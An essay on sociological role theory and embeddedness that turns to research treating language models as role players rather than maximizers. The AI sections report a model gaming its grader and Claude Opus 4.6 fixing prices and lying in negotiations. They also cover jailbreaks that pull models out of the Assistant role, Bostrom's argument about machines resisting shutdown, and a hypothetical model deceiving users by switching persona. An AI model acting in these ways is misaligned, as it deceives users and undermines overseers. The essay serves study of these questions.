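But if nobody can observe the free person, as Kant's solution implies, nobody can point to the place in Schmidt's life where his freedom makes a difference. Šubrt says that Dahrendorf asked where there was room for freedom in a world of roles and left the question unanswered. Crouch credits him with the answer that people have many roles, with expectations of different strength, and can exploit the differences. Schmidt, for example, might use a mandatory staff meeting as an excuse to miss a club dinner. Dahrendorf did say that roles leave people an area they can shape for themselves.

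But room to manoeuvre between roles is a different freedom from Kant's. A sociologist can watch Schmidt avoid the dinner and, with enough data, might learn to predict it, so the avoidance belongs to his empirical character. A person could have either freedom without the other. A prisoner, for example, could have no room to manoeuvre between roles and still be free in Kant's sense.

### The German role debate

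The essay's first systematic critics were philosophical anthropologists, who ask what sort of creature a human being is. Dahrendorf had not expected criticism from them. The best known were Helmuth Plessner and Arnold Gehlen. As Zheng recounts, they objected to his contrast between a whole, free person and a society that takes this wholeness away, which they considered an outdated German habit of thought. They argued that people have never lived outside society and could not survive there. Roles make it possible for strangers to deal with one another. Parents can leave a child with Schmidt because he is the teacher, although they know almost nothing else about him. When bad institutions make roles oppressive, people need better institutions rather than a life without roles. Gehlen added that Dahrendorf was behaving more like a politician than a sociologist.

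Plessner also denied that people have a truer self underneath their roles. He described the human being as a kind of double, who can have a private side only because there is a public one to set against it. On this view, Schmidt is no more his real self reading in his armchair than he is at the blackboard.

This is a strong objection to the claim about depersonalization. A newborn has no developed personality to surrender, and a child acquires one largely by dealing with other people, which is close to what Wrong meant by becoming human. An adult can still lose something to a role, as when a lively student turns into a dull official, but that is a risk of some roles, not the invariable result of socialization. The objection is weaker against Dahrendorf's use of Kant, because Kant's free person was never supposed to have lived before or outside society.

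The American sociologist Peter Berger took up Plessner's idea. He admitted that a world of roles looks like an enormous prison, but argued that people can show their freedom only inside it. Goffman described one way of doing this, called role distance, in which people perform a role while letting others see that there is more to them than the role. Schmidt would show role distance if he read out a pompous school regulation in a slightly mocking voice.

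Friedrich Tenbruck and Hans Paul Bahrdt complained that Dahrendorf treated roles as finished sets of rules that people merely carry out. Bahrdt gave the example of a new university lecturer facing his first audience, who does not know which tie to wear or what to do with his hands. No rule covers this, and the audience may have no expectations either. So he tries something, watches how people react, and adjusts. In time he may do things that no lecturer has done before, and the role will have changed. This objection does not assume a hidden self. Dahrendorf built his model to predict conduct from social position, but nobody could have predicted the lecturer's conduct that way, because some of the expectations did not exist until he had acted.

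Jürgen Habermas, the Frankfurt School philosopher and sociologist, was more sympathetic to Dahrendorf. He agreed with the critics that people are not always powerless in their roles, but he thought that they often are, and that sociologists should find out how people could free themselves. Unlike Dahrendorf, he thought roles had become external constraints with the rise of industrial capitalism and its division of labour. If he was right, the lone individual confronted by an oppressive society belongs to a particular period, and Dahrendorf had presented that situation as universal.

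Other readers thought homo sociologicus accurately described real people. Zheng cites the sociologist Frigga Haug as an example of those who accepted that modern people were thoroughly alienated in their roles and therefore thought it naive to expect sociologists to liberate them. Dahrendorf had warned against mistaking the model for a description of people, though his own talk of depersonalization had encouraged the mistake.

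Dahrendorf replied to his critics in "Sociology and Human Nature", which became the postscript to his essay. He argued that they had mistaken an assumption for a theory of human nature. Sociologists assume that people behave according to their roles because this helps them explain social life, which is a different task from describing what human beings are really like. The assumption can help with that explanation even if it isn't true of any living person.

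Dahrendorf's reply is a good answer to critics who accused him of believing that people are nothing but their roles. It does little to answer the case of Bahrdt's lecturer, which challenges the assumption as a means of explanation. It also doesn't save the claim that socialization depersonalizes, because that claim is about what happens to real people. Dahrendorf later jokingly dismissed the book as an error of his youth.

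### What it would take for the model to be true

Homo sociologicus was therefore a model, but one that Dahrendorf thought people could come to resemble. In a 1972 book he called Riesman's other-directed person "the twin-brother of homo sociologicus". Kühne reports that Dahrendorf described this person as someone who wants to be loved rather than opposed, and whose thoughts and actions have become a calculable product of norms and institutions. Dahrendorf feared for democracy in a country of such people, because democracy requires citizens to speak up for their own interests. He also thought that nothing would ever change there, since people who look over their neighbour's shoulder before saying anything will not start anything new.

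Even this person has given something up and might want it back. A being that consisted only of its roles would be stranger. If Schmidt were one, a complete list of his positions and the expectations attached to them would include everything about him that affected his conduct. His roles could still conflict, because parents and superiors would still want him to give different marks, and he would presumably give way to whoever could impose the heavier sanction.

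But he could never experience the conflict Šubrt describes, in which a person has to play a role that does not suit him or goes against his conscience. He could mock a school regulation only if another of his roles called for mockery. Socialization could not depersonalize him, because he would have no self apart from his roles. Homo sociologicus would be a description of him. An observer might take him for an unusually obliging teacher until his superiors ordered something cruel that none of his other roles forbade, and he did it.

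## Why did Granovetter say that both kinds of actor ignore social relations?

A Schmidt who consisted only of his roles would treat all colleagues alike and all mothers alike. It would not matter to him that one colleague had taught his classes for a month while he was ill, or that another had once reported him to the headmaster. Granovetter thought that a theory that ignored such past dealings could not explain how people treat one another. In his 1985 article he argued that economists ignored them as thoroughly as the sociologists whom Wrong had criticized.

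Granovetter said both sides missed *embeddedness*, meaning that what people do depends on their ongoing relations with particular others and on the wider network those others belong to. He called an actor without such ties "atomized" and argued that *homo economicus* and the oversocialized actor are both atomized, for different reasons.

### Isolated by interest, isolated by upbringing

The undersocialized actor is the easier case, because traders in a perfectly competitive market don't need to know each other, and friendships between them can only interfere with competition. Adam Smith complained that people of the same trade seldom meet without conspiring to raise prices. He wanted to repeal a rule that made them sign a public register, because they could use it to find each other. Granovetter thought this remedy was rather lame but revealing, since Smith had recognized that perfect competition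 requires traders to stay strangers.

The oversocialized actor, unlike the undersocialized one, has been shaped by society, but that happened long ago. He has learned society's rules and applies them to everyone he meets, so the people he deals with have little effect on him. Granovetter compared this kind of influence to the God of the deists, who sets the world going and then leaves it alone.

He found this picture among economists who were trying to take society seriously. Michael Piore, for example, had argued that workers from middle-class backgrounds make decisions by rational choice, those from working-class backgrounds by custom, and those from lower-class backgrounds by command. If so, an observer who knew a worker's class background could predict how he would behave at work without knowing whom he worked with.

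Granovetter saw both extremes in *Leviathan*. In his reading, Hobbes's people distrust everyone, hand all their rights to a ruler, and then behave meekly and honourably. That is a little unfair to Hobbes, because his people can cooperate before they have a ruler, for example to rob a farmer.

Granovetter's charge of isolation fits an actor driven by conscience better than one driven by the wish for approval. Someone who seeks approval has to pay attention to the people around him, and the factory workers Wrong mentioned cared what their own workmates thought. Granovetter combined the two motives when he summarized Wrong. His argument still applies to an actor like Zetterberg's, who wants as much approval as he can get from anyone. Such an actor watches his audience closely, but he values an old friend's approval no more than equal approval from a new acquaintance.

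Granovetter argued that economists ignored social relations even when they studied relationships, such as those between husbands and wives in Gary Becker's work or between workers and supervisors in the work of others. Their models described people only by their roles and left out both the pair's shared history and their ties to other people. The pair was therefore isolated in the same way as the lone individual in other economic models. He added that these economists were using an oversocialized assumption, that people do what their roles prescribe, to preserve an undersocialized theory.

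### A supplier, a stranger and a partner of ten years

Granovetter used no mathematics, but a simple formula, invented here as an illustration, makes the gap easy to see:

utility = payoff − *w* × *d*

Here *d* is the distance between what the actor does and the norm for the actor's role, and *w*, the norm weight, is how much the actor minds that distance. Economists already use formulas like this. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, give one for games of cooperation, in which the penalty for breaking a norm grows with the square of the shortfall. The undersocialized and oversocialized actors differ only in *w*, which is near zero for the first and very large for the second.

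Suppose a supplier can gain 10 by shipping bad goods, but the expected penalty is 4, so his payoff is 6. Shipping good goods gives a payoff of 0. The norm is to ship good goods, so *d* is 1 if he cheats and 0 if he does not.

| Actor | Norm weight | Utility of cheating a stranger | Utility of cheating a partner of ten years | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersocialized | 0 | 6 | 6 | Cheats both |
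| Oversocialized | 100 | −94 | −94 | Cheats neither |

A supplier with a norm weight below 6 cheats, and one with a weight above 6 is honest. Both treat the stranger and the old partner the same, because the formula has no term for the partner or their ten years of business. We can test any actor, including a language model, in the same way, by changing only the partner and the shared past and seeing whether the actor's conduct changes.

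An economist would object that the penalty should be larger for cheating the old partner, who might take his orders elsewhere. If those orders are worth 9, the total penalty rises to 13, and even a supplier with no conscience ships good products. The objection is fair, and Granovetter counted the wish for future business among the reasons continuing relations keep people honest, but he denied that it was the only one. People who have traded for years often come to expect loyalty from each other even when it isn't profitable.

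To represent this, the formula needs another term, an amount subtracted for harming this particular person. If that amount is 0 for the stranger and 8 for the partner, and the penalty stays at 4, the supplier without a conscience would gain 6 by cheating the stranger but lose 2 by cheating the partner, so he now cheats only the stranger. For any pair, the amount would have to change with what the two did to each other and with who else knew them both.

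### Trust and the openings it gives to cheats

By the 1980s, economists had two main explanations for why business life is not full of fraud. Some pointed to clever arrangements that make cheating expensive. For instance, a firm may hold back part of its workers' pay until late in their careers, so that anyone it dismisses for slacking loses a lot of money. Granovetter objected that such arrangements substitute for trust rather than create it. He argued that if nothing else restrained people, they would look for ways around the rules.

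Other economists, such as Kenneth Arrow, thought that societies develop a general morality. Granovetter agreed that some such thing must exist, or people would be afraid to hand a petrol station attendant a 20-dollar bill for five dollars' worth of petrol. But it isn't reliable, and some stations demand exact change after dark. He thought general morality was the main reason people were honest only in cases like that of an economist who leaves a tip in a roadside restaurant far from home. The economist and the waiter are strangers who will probably never meet again, and nobody who matters to either will hear about the tip. The tip is also small, and he wondered how well this morality would hold up if honesty cost a lot.

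People in business usually prefer to deal with someone they know, or with someone a friend has dealt with. They already have their own experience to draw on, and it is more detailed than any general reputation. Granovetter compared two fires to show how social relations affect behavior. In a burning theatre, each person has reason to rush for the door because nobody can be sure that the others will walk, but families in burning houses do not trample one another because each member is confident that the others can be relied on.

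In *The Impact of Social Structure on Economic Outcomes*, Granovetter (2005) later defined trust as the belief that others will behave properly even when they would clearly gain more by behaving badly. By this definition, a buyer who relies only on a supplier's fear of losing orders does not trust that supplier.

Trust also makes betrayal easier. Embezzlers depend on it, because people rarely let strangers manage their accounts. Similarly, a buyer who has dealt with a supplier for ten years may have stopped inspecting deliveries. Suppose the supplier could therefore gain 25 by shipping bad goods, with an expected penalty of only 1. After subtracting another 8 for harming a friend, the supplier still gains 16 by cheating.

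Social relations also help cheats work together. Rigging bids takes several people who can rely on one another's silence, and they usually know each other already. War requires allies, so people without relations could only quarrel in pairs. Granovetter therefore thought that Hobbes had exaggerated how much disorder such people could cause.

Granovetter saw in the diamond trade that social relations can both deter fraud and make it possible. Merchants seal valuable deals with a handshake because they belong to a close community in which news of cheating travels fast. In the same trade, the owner of a diamond company defrauded a finance firm with invoices for sales that had never taken place, and he needed his accounting staff's help to do it. When one of them cooperated with investigators, he hired someone to murder her and her assistant, and the killer also shot three television technicians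 who came to their aid.

### Williamson on markets and firms

Granovetter applied his idea to the work of the economist Oliver Williamson, who had asked in 1975 why some business takes place between separate firms and some inside a single one. Williamson's answer starts with transactions that require an investment that is useless elsewhere, like the parts maker's plant built for one car company. No contract can foresee everything that might happen over twenty years. Williamson also assumed that people will lie when they gain from it, which he called opportunism. Two separate firms in this position will haggle endlessly or end up in court. If one buys the other, a manager can settle their disputes by giving an order, so this kind of business tends to move inside a firm.

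Granovetter thought Williamson's argument resembled Hobbes's, with the market as the state of nature and the boss as the sovereign. He also thought Williamson had underestimated how orderly dealings between firms were. The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay had found in 1963 that businessmen rarely sued each other and often settled disputes without looking at the contract. Some salesmen and purchasing agents had dealt with each other for as long as 25 years. In Massachusetts, Robert Eccles found that house builders very rarely used more than two or three subcontractors in any one trade, although many others were available.

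Williamson also overrated obedience inside firms. The sociologist Melville Dalton described a chemical plant whose head office sent people to make surprise counts of spare parts. Someone usually warned the managers in secret, and they hid parts in dirty basements or in departments the counters had already visited. Dalton thought they cooperated better on this than on their official work. Granovetter thought the managers' behaviour made good sense given their ambitions and alliances, though it went against the firm's interest and an economist might call it irrational. He wanted to keep rational action as a working hypothesis, as long as theorists allowed that people also pursue the company of others, approval, status and power.

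Granovetter admitted that nobody had such detailed accounts for a representative sample of firms, so critics could call Dalton's findings exceptional. Williamson had acknowledged that personal contacts and fear of ostracism sometimes restrain firms. They disagreed about how common such restraint is, which is a question for research. Granovetter predicted that firms should feel little pressure to merge if a stable network of personal relations connects them and keeps them honest, even if their dealings are complicated. The pressure should be stronger where there is no such network or the people in it are in conflict.

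### Dress firms in New York

Apart from that prediction, the argument was hard to test, because almost any outcome seems to fit if relations can lead to either honesty or fraud. In *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*, Uzzi (1996) complained that the concept was too vague and set out to specify what close ties do and when they stop helping. He studied the makers of better-quality dresses in New York, where manufacturers send out work to sewing and cutting contractors. Economists would expect an anonymous market to do well in this industry, because starting a workshop is cheap and there are hundreds to choose from.

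Uzzi first spent 117 hours interviewing 43 people at 23 firms. The interviewees distinguished "market" relationships, in which the parties discuss only money, from "close" or "special" ones. One contractor had cut a new customer's fabric for 40 cents a garment when the work was worth 80. He knew almost nothing about her and had no contract, but a mutual friend had asked him to help her. The discount came through that friend and can't be explained by his role as her contractor or by any history between them, as one would expect if the wider network matters as well as the pair.

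Another manufacturer was moving all its production to Asia. It gave its close contractors nine months' notice, so that they could look for other work, and told the rest nothing. The warning was risky, because contractors who know that a customer is leaving have less reason to do good work. An economist who explains loyalty by the hope of future orders would expect it to collapse. A contractor told Uzzi separately that he had kept up his quality in return for the warning. This is only one case, and the manufacturer may have wanted to stay on good terms with some contractors in New York in case the move went badly. Still, the contractors it warned and those it did not had the same role, so a theory of roles would not explain the difference in how it treated them.

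For a broader test, Uzzi used union records covering 484 contractors, 125 of which went out of business in 1991. He measured closeness by how concentrated a contractor's work was among manufacturers, squaring each manufacturer's share of the work and adding the results. A contractor that did 40, 50 and 10 per cent of its work for three manufacturers would score 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01, or 0.42, while one that worked for a single manufacturer would score 1. After adjusting for the contractors' age, size and location, his statistical model predicted that 27 per cent of those with the most scattered work would fail, compared with 14 per cent of those with the most concentrated.

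Contractors were also more likely to survive if their manufacturers had a mixture of close and distant ties to other contractors than if those ties were nearly all close or nearly all distant. When Uzzi combined these effects with membership of a group of firms linked by family, friendship or shared ownership, the predicted failure rate was about 24 per cent for badly placed contractors and about 7 per cent for well-placed ones. Uzzi (1997), in *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks*, explained that too much closeness can cut firms off from outside information and leave them exposed to sudden shocks.

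These figures cover a single year and cannot show whether steady work helped contractors survive. As Uzzi acknowledged, manufacturers may give steady work to contractors that were going to survive anyway. Concentrated business is also an imperfect sign of friendship, since a contractor with one customer may just be dependent on it. But his interviewees told him that it did indicate a close tie, and dependence alone is an unlikely explanation for a lower failure rate.

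The records do not support Granovetter on every point. He had written that the anonymous market is virtually nonexistent, but more than 80 per cent of the manufacturers' ties accounted for a tenth or less of their business. Many of these were presumably the impersonal deals that people described in the interviews. The close ties were few but accounted for a lot of work, and about half the manufacturers sent at least a quarter of their work to one main contractor.

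Studies of other industries have found similar effects, though some cases fit less well. In *Embeddedness in the Making of Financial Capital*, Uzzi found that firms with social ties to their lender paid lower interest on loans. Granovetter reports a study of hotels in Sydney, where managers who were friends with their competitors did better and found it easier to avoid price wars. Their guests presumably paid higher prices as a result. In peasant markets, customers who always buy from the same seller often pay more than the competitive price.

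### What embeddedness leaves out

Krippner (2001), in *The Elusive Market*, argued that the concept of embeddedness had outlived some of its usefulness. Krippner, Granovetter and colleagues (2004), in *Polanyi Symposium*, debated this at a conference in California. She agreed with Granovetter that economists and Parsons's followers share an atomized actor, but thought he had overlooked their shared belief that the economy and society are separate realms. Sociologists who followed Granovetter kept finding friendship and long acquaintance behind business deals, but they left quick purchases between strangers to the economists, as if nothing about them were social. Krippner thought that even those purchases depend on past political struggles over the rules of exchange. In the supplier example, she might ask who decided which goods count as bad, and how the penalty for shipping them came to be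 4.

Granovetter conceded the main point, that impersonal markets still rest on institutions, culture and rules that people had to create. For example, when traders in Chicago first considered an official exchange for options (rights, but not obligations, to buy or sell something later at a fixed price), most of them associated the idea with gambling. Its supporters had to persuade them otherwise before anyone could trade options there anonymously. But Granovetter blamed his followers for the narrowness that Krippner disliked, and compared their work to cheap copies of an Armani suit. He was partly justified, because he had acknowledged in his 1985 article that it said little about the large historical forces that shape networks. Beckert (2007), in *The Great Transformation of Embeddedness*, likewise concluded that making embeddedness the core concept of economic sociology limits what sociologists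 can say about the economy as a whole.

By then, Granovetter told the conference, he rarely used the word "embeddedness" because people had stretched it to mean almost anything. It had been ambiguous from the start, since the economic historian Karl Polanyi had used it decades earlier in a somewhat different sense. Granovetter admitted that he had forgotten this until a colleague wrote to congratulate him on reviving the word. He still used the idea in 2005, when he described the economy as socially embedded to the extent that it depends on anything non-economic, including culture, politics and religion. This is much broader than his original claim about relations between particular people, and it is hard to see what it would exclude.

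Fred Block, another sociologist at the conference, worried that in rebelling against Parsons his colleagues had made it difficult to talk about morality. He mentioned a Kansas City pharmacist who diluted his patients' cancer drugs and explained that he had a large tax bill and had promised money to his church's building fund. Patients can't taste the difference, and knowing the pharmacist for twenty years would not have helped them detect it. In such cases, people depend heavily on the general conscience that Granovetter had thought too weak to support most of economic life. In *Society and Economy*, Granovetter (2017) gave norms and values their own chapter and wrote that social networks alone explain only a modest amount in most situations.

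## Why are language models described as role players rather than maximizers?

Computer scientists also used the undersocialized actor. In *Is Language Social Action?*, Castelle (2026) observes that researchers who built computer simulations of societies in the 1990s took their idea of an agent from economics, and that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made similar assumptions in the leading artificial intelligence textbook of the time. A simulated agent assessed its situation and chose from a short list of actions, such as trading, cheating or changing neighbourhoods. Castelle has not yet seen one that could speak.

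People who worried about advanced AI often imagined a far more capable agent of this kind, a *maximizer*, which picks whatever action scores highest on a fixed measure of value. The systems that were developed were very good at using language, and many researchers now describe them as role players instead.

### The maximizer

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that has the goal of making people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), used the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The imagined machine likewise does exactly what its makers asked for, and the harm comes from what they left out of the request.

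Bostrom also argued that almost any goal gives a capable machine, even one that is not hostile or greedy, a reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off, because both help it reach the goal. Hobbes had reasoned similarly that a farmer with modest wishes still does well to strike first. Russell concluded that engineers should stop giving machines fixed goals and leave them uncertain about what people want, so that the machines have a reason to ask and to accept correction.

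A maximizer of this sort is undersocialized but need not be selfish, since its makers might give it a goal that helps people, such as curing malaria. In the formula for the supplier and his bad goods, the maximizer's norm weight would be zero, and it would have no term for a partner of ten years. It might understand norms very well, as the calculating customer in the bakery queue does, but it would keep a promise only when doing so raised its score.

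With enough ingenuity, anyone can describe any behaviour as maximizing something. For example, a waiter who obeys every rule of his restaurant maximizes the number of rules he obeys. The contrast with a role player is therefore useful only if "maximizer" means something that pursues a fairly simple goal, fixed in advance, by whatever means work. A role player instead starts from what a certain kind of character would do in the situation.

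### A cleaner who knows what a phone is

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argued that the Midas stories belonged to an earlier time, when researchers expected powerful AI to come from rational calculation or from *reinforcement learning*, trial-and-error training that strengthens whatever earns a reward. In one of their examples, which dates from 2016, a cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put a stray phone aside for its owner. The designers of a reward-maximizing robot would have to write this exception, and countless others like it, into the reward.

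A language model has already learned from human text that people want their phones back, so its designers can simply tell it to behave like a human janitor. Leibo and colleagues thought such systems went wrong less by ignoring side effects than by "forgetting which part they are meant to play". They were thinking of *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. They found it simpler to say that a jailbroken model has broken a norm than to say, as some researchers do, that it has learned a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended.

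Leibo and colleagues built their own theory around *appropriateness*, meaning whatever guides people towards some conduct and away from other conduct in a given setting. In this theory, a person acts by completing a pattern, with the brain producing a likely next step from what has happened so far, much as a language model produces a likely next word. They do not claim that people "really are" like this, and they ask readers to judge the idea by its usefulness.

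Among strangers, what is appropriate depends on norms, and the patterns of approval and disapproval behind them persist through precedent. People can state some norms as rules, but not all of them. Nobody can say precisely how close to stand in conversation, yet everyone notices when someone gets it wrong. Among friends and relatives, appropriateness also depends on what these particular people have done before. If two friends take turns paying for dinner, who should pay tonight depends on who paid last time.

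Wrong might have recognized this person, whose conduct depends so much on custom and other people's disapproval. But unlike Parsons's theory, this one gives personal history a place, which Granovetter said the oversocialized picture lacked, and does not rely on shared values. Leibo and colleagues believe that discussion cannot resolve all of a society's disagreements, and that courts, legislatures and norms for handling conflict hold the society together anyway. They therefore criticize much AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, for assuming that humanity has a common goal to discover.

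They also admit that appropriate conduct can be bad. People in slave-owning societies considered slavery appropriate. In offices today, colleagues ask women more often than men to take on thankless tasks, and women more often agree. An AI system that always behaved appropriately would adopt such habits along with the good ones.

### What the maximizer's defenders can say

In Bostrom's account, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into smiles, even if it knew that its makers did not mean this. A confidence trickster also understands what his victims want, but does not aim to provide it. Evidence that language models grasp common sense therefore does not show that common sense governs what they do.

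This is the best answer to Leibo and colleagues, though it is stronger when applied to a machine with a separate, hand-written goal. A model that has learned only to continue text has no such goal guiding it while it cleans the room. Its understanding of the word "janitor" produces its behaviour. It is unclear whether later training adds something else.

In December 2024, Leibo and colleagues wrote that the most powerful systems had all learned by imitating human language and had not emerged from reinforcement learning. That was already a simplification, because companies were using reinforcement learning to train models on people's ratings. It is less accurate now that developers make much heavier use of training on task results. Training that rewards code for passing tests rewards any method of passing them, including methods a conscientious programmer would refuse to use. OpenAI researchers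 caught one model gaming the grading system during its training.

Some evidence suggests that models trained in this way calculate more. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* tested several models on standard economic games. GPT-4o cooperated excessively and responded only weakly to incentives, while reasoning models such as o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, came closer to maximizing their payoffs. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

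Both results fit either *homo economicus* or a role player. A role player would have reason to play for a game's stated payoffs, and the ruthless businessman is a familiar figure in novels and newspapers. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* also trained models on small sets of examples, some built around a purely self-interested actor and others around one who also asks what would happen if everybody did the same, and the models' behaviour shifted. If modest training can make a model more or less calculating, calculation may be another part it can play. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know how the behaviour arises.

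### How predicting text produces characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, give the most developed account of language models as role players, which they call the *persona selection model*. They credit the basic idea to earlier writers, including the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and the pseudonymous essayist janus.

During pretraining, a language model might have to continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, without knowing that he has wanted the same job for years. To continue it, the model must keep track of what each of them wants and knows. By the end of pretraining, the model resembles an author who can write many characters.

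A language model can serve as a crude chatbot even before post-training. In 2021, researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a new question, and the model answered in the manner of that assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training mainly refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply in that situation, because training on it should make the Assistant more like that sort of character.

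Suppose, for example, that the model treats the Assistant as 90 per cent likely to be a patient tutor and 10 per cent likely to be a show-off. A training reply then contains a Latin quotation that nobody asked for. The tutor would write such a reply one time in ten and the show-off six times in ten. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the probability of the show-off rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40 per cent. After a second such reply, it rises to 80 per cent.

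Later work has written the account as a formula. *R$^2$A* (2026) splits a model's behaviour into the selection of a persona and its realization in what the model does. For a list of separate characters, this amounts to:

P(behaviour) = sum over all characters of P(character) × P(behaviour, given that character)

In the example, the chance of an unwanted Latin quotation starts at 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 15 per cent. After two training replies, it rises to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 50 per cent. The show-off's other habits, such as correcting people's grammar, also become more likely, although no training reply contained them. The formula describes what the network does overall and does not require separate parts for choosing a character and playing it. Marks and colleagues also think it goes too far to treat all post-training as this kind of update.

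One cited experiment fits the role-player account especially well. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. This is what an author who had learned that fact about the character would do, whereas a set of trained reflexes would not change because of a statement about a character. Models also sometimes describe themselves in ways that no company would reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, presumably because it was drawing on human shopkeepers.

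However, this account can explain too much. Language models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake that is not typical of people. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the model as author rather than to the character it plays, just as a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who believes it too. That is reasonable for arithmetic. But if every inhuman act is attributed to the author's limits, no behaviour could count against the theory. Sociologists had the same problem when they could explain any action by either a desire for approval or conscience. The best remedy is to predict results before running the experiment.

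The Assistant is also an unusual role because, as *LLMs roleplay characters* points out, the first chatbots had no training text about it. There were plenty of fictional robots, but they tended to speak stiffly and could do more than answer messages. The first Assistant was therefore like Bahrdt's new lecturer, who had to try something because no expectations existed yet. Today's models learn from a great deal of text about how earlier chatbots behaved, and there is some evidence that they conform to it.

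### Where the Assistant sits inside the network

If the Assistant is one character among many, researchers should be able to find it among the others inside the network. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for it in three models with public weights (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They drew up 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each role, they combined five instructions to play it with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. They then averaged the activity in a middle layer of the network over the replies that fitted the role, which gave each role a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

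They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points differs most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professionals, such as reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary Assistant was at the professional end, within 0.03 of the extreme on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other leading directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end. Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* as the difference between the Assistant's average activity and the average for all the other roles. This axis pointed in roughly the same direction as the main one.

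Some of the points came from replies in which the model had only half taken on its role and still identified itself as an AI, so the main direction may partly reflect how fully a model was playing its role. But moving a model's activity along this direction does change what the model does. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that a laboratory at the Chinese company Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activity away from the Assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

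The axis seems to exist before post-training creates the Assistant. Lu and colleagues took it from post-trained models and added it to the activations of Gemma and Llama models that had only been pretrained. These models then completed "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapy and consulting, and less often with religious callings. Post-training apparently builds the Assistant from helpful human types and adds the idea of being an AI afterwards.

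It does not fix the Assistant very firmly. The researchers had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to fifteen turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant while they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Prompts that asked for a harmful character drew harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for the same kinds of harmful question on their own. When the researchers kept the activity in two of the models from falling below a set level on the axis, harmful replies to such prompts fell by nearly 60 per cent, and the models got no worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

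Lu and colleagues concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. The three models they tested are small compared with the leading commercial ones, which may stay in that role more reliably. Still, a model that a few sentences from a user could move out of its role would not be a very good example of successful socialization.

The Assistant seems to be more than one role among many. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama 3.1 70B summarize news articles as 22 characters and then asked it, in each character, whether it had written a given summary. As the Assistant, it gave on average an 89 per cent chance that it had written the librarian's summaries and a 5 per cent chance that it had written the pirate's. When it played a pirate or a dragon, its answers depended largely on how predictable the text was for that character relative to the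 Assistant. G. also tried each of the 22 characters as the baseline in place of the Assistant, and none predicted the most distinctive characters' answers as well. These are correlations from a single model, but they suggest that the Assistant remains a point of reference even while the model is playing another character.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls the Assistant a privileged persona. It uses "persona" only for stable regions of the space that Lu and colleagues mapped, so a character the model voices for one line of a story may not be a persona.

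### Is anyone behind the mask?

Even a complete description of the Assistant might leave out something that affects what the system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this, with the *masked shoggoth*, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, at one end. On this view, the network itself has aims, possibly very strange ones, and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. An actor could similarly use the role of Hamlet to demand higher pay for actors. In an unfamiliar situation, the shoggoth might stop playing the Assistant altogether.

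The *operating system* view, at the other end, is that the network is a neutral machine for running characters. On this view, any goal the Assistant pursues belongs to the Assistant, and the network has no more purpose of its own than the laws of physics do.

The *router*, a simple mechanism that picks which character to run, lies between them. Suppose a company trains a model to keep people talking, and the model comes to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system then holds the user's attention even though none of the characters is trying to. A router can also produce deception. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If the model is trained to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might answer questions about them as Bob. This misleads the user, but a sociologist who studied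 only the roles would find nothing wrong with either one, because Bob honestly doesn't know and Alice never speaks.

The evidence is mixed. Outside the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a programming file and completed the file. One might expect a hidden agent with its own aims to show itself in that setting, but none did.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea of a neutral machine. The researchers wrote a message in the user's voice that offered two tasks and used a coin flip to choose between them. Heads meant working out a probability with dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training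 typically gave the two results about equal chances. Claude favoured the result the Assistant would have preferred, even though it was completing the user's words rather than the Assistant's.

The result could mean that the network has acquired preferences of its own, as the shoggoth view would suggest, or that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes, which would fit the operating system view. Either way, it counts against the simplest theory, that a post-trained model is still only predicting text.

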